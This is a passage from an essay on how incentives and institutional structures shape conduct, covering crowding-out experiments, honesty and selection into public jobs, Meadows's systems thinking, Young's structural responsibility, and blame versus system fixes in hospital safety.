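Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't involve morals. Before the fine, parents didn't know what a centre would do if they kept coming late, and some may have feared that it would refuse to keep their child. They learned from the small fine that the owner had nothing worse in mind, and they still knew this after the fine ended. On this account, the parents had been weighing the consequences of lateness all along. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and six centres with one small fine are weak evidence for a general law about human motives.

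### Fifty experiments, and what came after

In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments and found that crowding out was common. Incentives sometimes strengthened people's wish to do the right thing instead, but this seemed rarer. Researchers often choose settings where they expect to find crowding out, so the count doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary life.

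They identified four ways this can happen. An incentive can reveal what the person imposing it thinks of others. It can suggest that a decision is a matter of business rather than ethics. It can make people feel controlled, and over time it can change the values they learn.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested what happens when people feel distrusted. One student received 120 points and could give some to another student, who got double. The recipient could require a minimum of 10 points or leave the giver free to choose. Givers left free gave an average of 23 points, and those who faced the minimum gave 17.5. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated this experiment four times, with 476 participants, in *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012). They too found that some people gave less when controlled, but the losses were usually too small to make control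 a mistake.

Blood donation has a similar history. In Sweden, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) offered students about $7 to become blood donors. The offer reduced the share of women willing to donate from 52 to 30 percent but had no clear effect on men. When the students could give the money to charity instead, the women's willingness recovered. But Nicola Lacetera and colleagues reviewed field studies of real donations in *Science* in 2013 and found that 18 of the 19 rewards tested had increased donations. Most were small gifts such as T-shirts and gift cards, which may feel more like thanks than payment.

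Payments for vaccination have also worked better than the theory might suggest. In 2021 Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered Swedes about $24 to get vaccinated against Covid-19. The offer raised the vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points, from 72 percent. In a 2023 follow-up, Florian Schneider and colleagues found no sign that the payment had made people less willing to get later doses or weakened their sense of moral duty.

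A small charge can also succeed when people understand it as a fair request. In 2002 Ireland put a 15-cent tax on plastic shopping bags. According to Frank Convery and colleagues (2007), yearly use fell from about 328 bags per person to 21. The tax was even smaller than the fine in Haifa, but it followed a publicity campaign about litter. Shoppers could also easily bring their own bags, while a parent stuck in traffic at four o'clock has no such easy alternative.

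These results weaken Frey's warning but do not refute it. Incentives usually push behaviour in the intended direction, and governments shouldn't avoid them for fear of corrupting citizens. The risk seems highest when a penalty is small, shows distrust and replaces a duty that most people were already fulfilling. Many rules designed for knaves fit that description when governments apply them to honest officials. In Ostrom's experiments, groups that talked and chose their own fines did well, which suggests that it also matters who makes the rule.

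### Who wants the job

Rules also affect who applies for a post. Huang, in *Huang Tsung-Hsi's Confucian critique of Emperors*, imagined that the first rulers worked thousands of times harder than other people and gained nothing from it, so some worthy men refused the throne. Once rulers could treat the empire as their private estate, everyone wanted to rule, and the throne attracted people who wanted to be rich.

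The economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang tested a modern version of this idea in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017). They asked 669 university students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher reported numbers. An honest student's rolls should total about 147 and would exceed 172 only about one time in a hundred. Roughly a third of the students reported totals that high. Those with higher totals were more likely to want a government job.

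A student who cheats for small sums won't necessarily become a corrupt official, so Hanna and Wang gave the same task to government nurses. Those who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Hanna and Wang also found that hiring the most able applicants would not have made the workforce more honest.

In Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world, the pattern is reversed. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues gave a similar test to more than 800 students at the University of Copenhagen for *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019). The more honest students were more likely to want public jobs, while the dishonest ones cared more about money and preferred the better-paid private sector.

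Suppose half of 1,000 graduates are dishonest, and 30 percent of the dishonest apply for public jobs but only 20 percent of the honest do. Then 150 dishonest and 100 honest graduates apply, so a government that dismisses a dishonest official and picks a replacement at random from the applicants has a 60 percent chance of hiring another dishonest one. If the two application rates were swapped, the chance would be 40 percent. If dishonest graduates apply because they want to take bribes, stricter enforcement could discourage them from applying and also improve the conduct of officials already in office.

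Neither study proves that corruption causes the difference, since India and Denmark differ in many other ways. In Russia, where corruption is widespread, Jordan Gans-Morse and colleagues (2021) found that students who wanted public careers cheated less than others, which does not fit the theory well. All three studies measured which jobs students wanted, not which they eventually got.

Higher pay can also change who applies, but not always in the same direction. Barfort and colleagues predicted that raising public wages in Denmark would attract more dishonest candidates. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, reports an experiment in Mexico that offered 5,000 pesos a month for public jobs in some places and 3,750 in others. The higher wage attracted more able applicants, who were at least as keen to serve the public. The same reform may therefore attract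 better officials in one country's labour market and worse ones in another's.

### Where Meadows stands

Meadows designs for ordinary people, who in her account can do harm despite decent motives if they lack information or face the wrong incentives. Hume, by contrast, asks the designer to assume that people are knaves. Her favourite remedies are also unlikely to offend well-meaning people. In her essay *Dancing With Systems*, Meadows suggests making every town that discharges wastewater into a river take its drinking water from downstream of its own outflow pipe, a rule that would work even if the mayor were selfish.

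She shows less concern about crowding out. When Dartmouth College removed the thermostats from its offices to save energy and controlled the heating from a central computer, she found that room temperatures swung more widely. She suggested returning the thermostats and charging professors for the energy they used. That is sensible if the charge covers the full cost, but the Haifa study suggests that a small fee might weaken professors' sense of duty to turn the heating down.

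The end of the essay sounds more like Xunzi. Meadows tells readers to care about more people, to "hold fast to the goal of goodness" and to "keep standards absolute". She bases this on a systems trap she calls drift to low performance. The news reports bad behaviour far more than good, so people come to expect less of one another and then behave worse.

Suppose 90 percent of officials are honest, but the news makes it look like 80. If new officials adopt the standard they see, honesty falls to 80 percent, the news makes it look like 70, and the decline continues. An absolute standard breaks this reinforcing loop because it does not depend on what other people seem to be doing. Goals are part of a system's structure, so asking for higher standards fits the rest of Meadows's argument. The loop also gives her a reason to reject Hume's maxim as a public message, because a government that tells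 everyone to expect knaves lowers the standard.

Meadows calls the erosion of morality in modern industrial culture the most damaging example of this trap, but she gives no evidence that people have become worse. In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and that Americans have said so in polls for about 70 years. Yet when surveys asked people how those around them were behaving at the time, their answers changed little over the decades. Meadows may well be right that bad news distorts what people expect of others, but behaviour doesn't seem to have worsened as her account predicts.

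She also argues that caring about others is practical, because everyone depends on the same system. A company cannot succeed if its workers fail, she writes, nor can the rich of Los Angeles if the city's poor fail. But well-informed selfishness cannot always replace goodness. A herder who cheats while nine neighbours show restraint can do very well for a while, and someone who keeps to an absolute standard among cheats may lose their place. Xunzi and Aristotle at least proposed to train people to hold firm under that pressure. Meadows says that systems thinking can take us only as far as analysis can go, and leaves the rest to "the human spirit".

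## Who is responsible when the structure produces the harm

Meadows thought that explaining narrow behaviour does not excuse it, so she did not absolve ordinary people whom a structure leads to do harm. But she said little about what they are responsible for. Someone can be "responsible" for a harm in the sense that they caused it, deserve blame for it, or have a duty to put it right. People are often responsible in one of these senses but not another. A toddler who breaks a vase, for example, caused the damage but doesn't deserve blame, and the parent has to sweep up.

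### Consequences that return to the decision-maker

Meadows's answer is mostly about design. She wanted systems to have "intrinsic responsibility", meaning feedback that brings the consequences of a decision "directly and quickly and compellingly" to the people who made it. A pilot has it because the pilot sits at the front of the plane. She thought rulers lost much of it when they no longer had to lead their troops into battle.

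Her rule that a town should draw its water from below its own wastewater pipe works in the same way. Suppose a decision brings someone a benefit b and does a total harm h, of which they bear a share s. They have a selfish reason to go ahead when

b > s × h

A town that saves $1 million a year by not treating its wastewater, and does $5 million of harm downstream, will keep polluting if it bears none of the harm. If moving its water intake makes it bear 30 percent of the harm, pollution costs the town $1.5 million and treatment becomes cheaper. Treatment is cheaper whenever the town bears more than 20 percent of the harm.

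Dartmouth lost this feedback when it took control of the thermostats away from the people in the rooms. When Meadows found her office too hot, she had to phone an office across campus, where the staff did not feel the heat themselves. They took hours or days to respond and often overcorrected, so she had to phone again. The feedback had been incomplete even when professors controlled their own thermostats, because they felt the temperature but never saw the bill.

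The feedback has to reach the person who decides, and an organisation can block it. A mayor who drinks bottled water may not mind if the town's tap water is bad. Delay is a problem too. Meadows suggested that neither insurers nor public funds should pay for illnesses caused by smoking, but lung cancer usually appears decades after the first cigarette, so this feedback is slow. The proposal also fits badly with the introduction to the same book, where she writes that drug addiction "is not the failing of an individual". By her own principle, it would make more sense to charge the tobacco company, which decides what to sell and can change it this year.

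### What a structural explanation explains

Whether a person deserves blame depends partly on what explains their conduct. In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, Haslanger (2015) starts with a dog treat inside a ball. Someone throws the ball, it rolls down a hill, and the treat ends up in a gully. Saying that the treat was in the ball and the ball rolled down the hill is a simpler and more useful explanation than tracing the treat's every movement. It would still hold if the throw had been higher or the treat had been a different flavour.

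Haslanger's second example, from Alan Garfinkel, is a class of 50 in which the teacher has decided to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her paper is the best. Its excellence alone doesn't explain the grade, since ten excellent papers would still have produced only one A. Haslanger uses such cases to separate a position in a structure from whoever occupies it, much as Meadows separates a post from its holder.

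The grading example also shows a limit of structural explanation. The teacher's rule explains why there is exactly one A, but Mary has it partly because of her work. Likewise, low pay and weak supervision may explain why about a tenth of a country's customs officers take bribes, but not why one officer does and the officer at the next desk doesn't. Someone who wants less bribery should look mainly at why the overall rate is what it is, while a court has to ask why a particular officer took bribes.

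Haslanger's main social example, taken from earlier feminist writers, is a couple called Lisa and Larry. They are equally able and have no prejudices about who should look after children. They have a baby, can't afford good childcare, and live where women earn on average 75 percent of what men earn, so Lisa gives up her job. If Larry earns $40,000 and Lisa $30,000, the family keeps $10,000 more a year than if Larry gave up his. Employers see that women often leave, so they trust them less with demanding jobs and pay them less. This is a reinforcing loop, and it can continue without anyone thinking that women are worse at their work.

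Haslanger says that quitting was Lisa's "only real option". This seems too strong, because it assumes that Larry wouldn't quit, and some couples would accept the lower income if he did. The structure makes one choice cheaper than the other, which explains the general pattern very well but any particular couple's decision less well. Ross (2021), in *What is social structural explanation?*, develops Haslanger's account by treating social structure as a causal constraint. Constraints vary in strength, so a weaker constraint presumably provides a weaker excuse.

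### Young on responsibility without guilt

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young asks who should do something about harms of this kind, using the example of clothing factories. Workers there, often girls of 13 or 14, work 10 to 16 hours a day in the busy season for less than the legal minimum wage. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought some of its clothes through an importer, which passed the order to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

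The workers' wages often came to less than 6 percent of the retail price, so doubling their pay might add less than $1.80 to the price of a $30 shirt. But a factory owner who doubles pay when competitors don't will probably lose the order to one of them. Many small contractors operate close to bankruptcy, and poor countries compete for their business by promising low taxes and few rules.

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Under it, we blame or punish someone who caused a harm voluntarily and knowingly. She thinks this model is indispensable for crimes but inadequate for a harm that millions of people produce by following accepted rules. She expects punishing one factory owner to do little, because two more factories will open elsewhere for every one that closes.

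She adds a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a duty to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. This duty concerns the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. A shopper who merely stops buying the shirts changes nothing for the workers. The workers share the duty too, since they know the factories best and have the most to gain, but they usually need outside support to organise safely.

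People with more power over the process have a greater duty. In her later work, Young also considered how much someone benefits from the injustice, how strong an interest they have in ending it, and how well they can organise with others. By these criteria, a retailer's head of purchasing would have a greater duty than a student with one cheap shirt. But the student can't use the criteria to work out how many evenings to give up, or whether to spend those evenings on factories or on homelessness. Young accepted that nobody can work on every injustice they contribute to.

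### Whether shared responsibility lets culprits escape

Young said that her model of shared responsibility adds to blame without replacing it, in reply to the worry that if everyone is responsible, the people who did most of the damage can escape blame. Managers who hire thugs to beat union organisers are guilty of a crime, and so are the thugs, but convicting them doesn't release the companies and customers further up the supply chain from their own duties.

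That answers the worry about obvious criminals, but Barry and Ferracioli (2013) raise a harder case in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. Suppose that people who could easily help improve the factories do nothing for twenty years while millions suffer. If responsibility is only forward-looking, their record doesn't count against them, and they have less reason to act now. Counting it against them would bring blame back into Young's account.

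The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a similar point in her foreword to Young's last book. She wrote that someone who has a duty and lets the time for it pass is "guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility". Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends Young by proposing sanctions that aim to disrupt unjust structures rather than to give people what they deserve. But one of his examples is disqualifying executives who "knowingly maintained harmful practices", and it is hard to see why their knowledge matters unless they are to blame. It seems better to accept Nussbaum's amendment. Young can keep her claim that people may have a duty to fix what they aren't guilty of, and add that neglecting this duty is itself a fault, especially for those with the power to act.

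Barry and Ferracioli also suspect that structural harms have culprits more often than Young suggests. One of her examples is Sandy, a single mother who risks homelessness although no landlord or agent has treated her wrongly. They answer that politicians decided how much to spend on social housing, and that voters can hold them to account for that decision. Maeve McKeown, whose 2024 book *With Power Comes Responsibility* is the subject of a column in The Irish Times (2024), excuses ordinary people because their contributions are "inadvertent or the product of social duress". But she classes sweatshops as a deliberate injustice, unlike climate change, which she considers purely structural. A company that knows about the conditions, profits from them and could afford to change them can't claim to have contributed by accident.

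Young also had a practical reason for avoiding blame. She thought accused people become defensive and look for somebody else to accuse. Barry and Ferracioli reply that campaigners against sweatshops got people's attention by blaming companies such as Nike. The evidence favours them on this point. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse (2010) compared Indonesian factories in the industries and districts that campaigners targeted with other factories, and found that the campaigns led to large increases in real wages. Some smaller factories closed, but overall employment did not fall significantly. As with the lists of America's worst polluters, blame seems to work when it falls on an organisation that can do something about the problem.

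### Person and system in hospitals

Hospitals have had to settle these questions in practice because their staff make mistakes that kill people. In *Human Error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason described two ways of responding to mistakes. In the person approach, an organisation attributes an error to someone's carelessness or forgetfulness and responds with discipline, retraining or posters. In the system approach, it expects people to make mistakes and tries to build defences that catch them. Reason argued that the same circumstances tend to provoke the same errors whoever is involved, which is Meadows's claim about replacement applied to accidents.

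James Reason compared a hospital's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and a patient is harmed only when the holes line up. Suppose a pharmacist, a nurse and a barcode scanner each miss one wrong prescription in ten. If they fail independently, one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if short staffing and a faulty network make each of them miss half on a bad night, one in eight gets through. The last person to handle the drug then looks like the culprit, although conditions that person didn't create made the harm 125 times as likely.

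The best-known success of this approach is a programme that Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, ran in intensive care units in Michigan. Doctors inserting a tube into a large vein had to follow a short list of steps, and nurses could stop anyone who skipped one. Infections fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of tube use to 1.4 within 18 months, but the study had no control group. When England copied the programme, infections also fell, but they were falling in units that hadn't yet joined as well, so the researchers attributed much of the fall to a wider trend.

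Pronovost then argued that the system approach had gone too far. In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, Wachter and Pronovost (2009) pointed to doctors who didn't wash their hands even after hospitals had trained them and put dispensers by every door. *Is it time to put no blame in the corner*, in Today's Hospitalist, quotes them calling "no blame" "simply the wrong tool" for such cases. According to Claims Journal's *Preventing Medical Errors* (2009), they based their case on an estimated 100,000 American deaths a year from infections, most of them caught in hospital. They proposed a one-week suspension from treating patients for doctors who persistently failed to wash their hands, and a two-week ban from the operating room for surgeons who skipped the safety check before an operation.

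This was a sensible proposal, and closer to Meadows's view than it sounds, because a penalty that everyone expects redesigns the system as well as holding individuals to account. Many American hospitals reported that staff cleaned their hands on only 30 to 70 percent of the occasions when they should have. Where so many doctors don't wash reliably, replacing a few would change little, but such a penalty could change what all of them do.

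Thomas Talbot and colleagues (2013) described a programme at Vanderbilt University's hospital in Tennessee that comes close to a test. The hospital sent out trained observers, made managers answer for their units' results and paid departments that met their targets. Hand cleaning rose from about half of the observed occasions to nearly nine in ten, and infections fell. However, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) found that staff at a Canadian hospital used soap and gel dispensers about three times as often when an observer was in sight, so the real improvement at Vanderbilt was probably smaller than the recorded one. The fall in infections still suggests that hand cleaning improved.

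### Sorting errors from recklessness

Most hospitals now try to combine the two approaches in what they call a just culture. In the version that David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, made popular, managers sort what someone did into one of three kinds:

- A human error is a slip, such as picking up the wrong bottle. The manager consoles the person and looks for a way to prevent the next one.
- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't see or thinks they can justify. The manager coaches them and asks what makes the shortcut attractive.
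- Reckless behaviour means knowingly taking a serious and unjustifiable risk. The manager disciplines the person, even if nobody got hurt.

Managers often use a substitution test to help decide whether someone is to blame. They ask whether another person with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blame is inappropriate. The test applies Meadows's thought experiment about replacing someone to personnel decisions.

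The test can make a rare slip look like one person's fault. If every nurse picks up the wrong bottle once in 10,000 times, another nurse would almost certainly have picked up the right one that day, so the fair question is whether that nurse would have been just as likely to slip. The test also excuses any bad habit that is common enough. Where most doctors don't wash their hands, a replacement probably wouldn't either, so by this test nobody is to blame and Wachter and Pronovost have no grounds for complaint.

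Managers are also supposed to ignore how badly things turned out, which is hard. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of real cases. Some read a version in which a temporary injury had been changed to a permanent one and everything else was the same. The share who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt, shows how much can depend on how each action is classified. In December 2017 she meant to give a 75-year-old patient a sedative before a scan. She typed its first two letters into a drug cabinet, used an override when the drug did not appear, and took out a paralysing drug instead. The patient died. Prosecutors said she had missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial. Her lawyer said nurses at the hospital used overrides every day because of problems with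 its software. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and the judge gave her three years' probation. Prosecutors charged nobody else. Choosing the wrong drug looks like a slip, and using the override looks like a shortcut that the hospital had made normal, but not reading the label is harder to classify.

There is little good evidence that just culture rules make patients safer. Marc Edwards (2018) surveyed 270 American hospitals and found that about four-fifths had adopted them. Most respondents thought the rules had helped, but objective measures of the hospitals' performance showed hardly any benefit, and hospital staff across the country still commonly expected punishment for mistakes. Many hospitals may have adopted the phrase and changed little else. Mersey Care, a health trust in north-west England, went further and replaced much of its disciplinary process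 with meetings about who had been hurt and what they needed. Kaur and colleagues (2019) estimated that this saved the trust about 1 percent of its costs, mainly because staff took less sick leave and spent less time suspended. Their before-and-after study covered only one organisation and didn't measure harm to patients. One of the researchers, Sidney Dekker, is also a leading advocate of the method.

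The sorting rules also do not cover the people who chose the software or set the staffing levels. Wachter (2012) noted in *Personal accountability in healthcare* that holding individuals to account raises new questions, including how much responsibility belongs to the institution. A hospital that applies the rules only to nurses and junior doctors is looking for recklessness only among the people with the least power to change the conditions.

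### Changing individuals or changing systems

Behavioural scientists have been divided over a wider version of this argument since about 2022, when Nick Chater and George Loewenstein published *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*. The paper distinguishes policies that try to improve individual choices from policies that change the system in which people choose. Chater and Loewenstein had both long worked on the first kind and had come to regret how much attention it received. They extended the argument in *It's on You* (2026).

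The first of their two main claims is that policies aimed at individuals usually achieve little. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) examined 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that make small changes to things like letters and forms. The trials covered 23 million people, and on average a nudge raised the share who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. Nudges are cheap, so even this can be worth having, but effects this small won't end obesity or climate change.

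The other claim is that companies have encouraged people to focus on individual behaviour because this protects the companies from regulation. Packaging and drinks companies helped found Keep America Beautiful, which ran a famous 1971 advertisement with the message that people start pollution and people can stop it. In the 2000s, the oil company BP popularised the personal carbon footprint and offered the public a calculator for it. This history is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that individual action is useless, since a company can promote a true idea for selfish reasons.

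The more important question is whether thinking about personal choices makes people less willing to support new laws. In six experiments, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose a green-energy nudge. The effect disappeared when they told people how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. But Gregg Sparkman and colleagues reported in *Moderating Spillover* (2021) that focusing on one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. The danger seems real but avoidable, and probably comes from exaggerating what small steps can do.

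In *Somebody Should Do Something* (2025), the philosophers Michael Brownstein, Alex Madva and Daniel Kelly reject the idea that we must choose between changing individuals and changing systems. They argue that laws and institutions change only when individuals act differently, and that individuals can rarely do much unless they join with others or use a position they already hold. The personal decisions that matter most are therefore those that affect structures. An accountant may cut carbon emissions much more by persuading the firm to move its pension fund than by cycling to work.

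The positions in the two books are closer than they may seem. Chater and Loewenstein also want people to act as citizens, and they object to treating social problems as failures of willpower. Brownstein and colleagues are right that individual and structural change depend on each other, but this doesn't settle what a government with a fixed budget should fund next. On that question, Chater and Loewenstein have the better case, at least for harms that continue mainly because they are profitable.

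### Who changes the structure

Meadows's argument faces a regress. She says that people act as their posts lead them to, so someone should redesign the posts. But the person who redesigns them also holds a post. If that post explains what the designer does, each reform seems to need an earlier one, without end.

The regress would be fatal if posts fully determined conduct, but Meadows thought only that a newcomer was unlikely to transform a system. The studies of managers and officials also found large differences between people in the same post. Posts differ in what they allow, which is why she made an exception for leaders who can change goals. This difference also affects blame, because a factory supervisor can truthfully say that the rules left little choice, while the minister who wrote them can't use that excuse as easily.

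Change can also start among people with no special power. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much such change can depend on one person. In an adapted version of his example, 100 clothing companies will each pay a living wage once a certain number of others do. The first owner needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first company acts, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 pay. But if an owner who needs two others replaces the one who needed only one, the first company raises its wages and nobody follows, even though the two groups of owners are almost identical.

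So replacing one person can sometimes determine whether a structure changes, even if that person has no authority over the others. But reformers can't know these thresholds in advance, and in most groups one replacement would make little difference. A law that requires everyone to pay the same wage avoids the problem, provided enough people will vote for it and enforce it.

Some rules also make it easier for later officials to change them. Meadows admired the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nobody yet knew how bad the damage was, so the treaty required governments to monitor it and meet again to revise the timetable. In 1990 they brought the cuts forward and added more chemicals, because the damage was worse than expected. Somebody still had to write that requirement, but a delegate who asked for faster cuts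 in 1990 did not have to rebel, because revising the timetable was part of the job.
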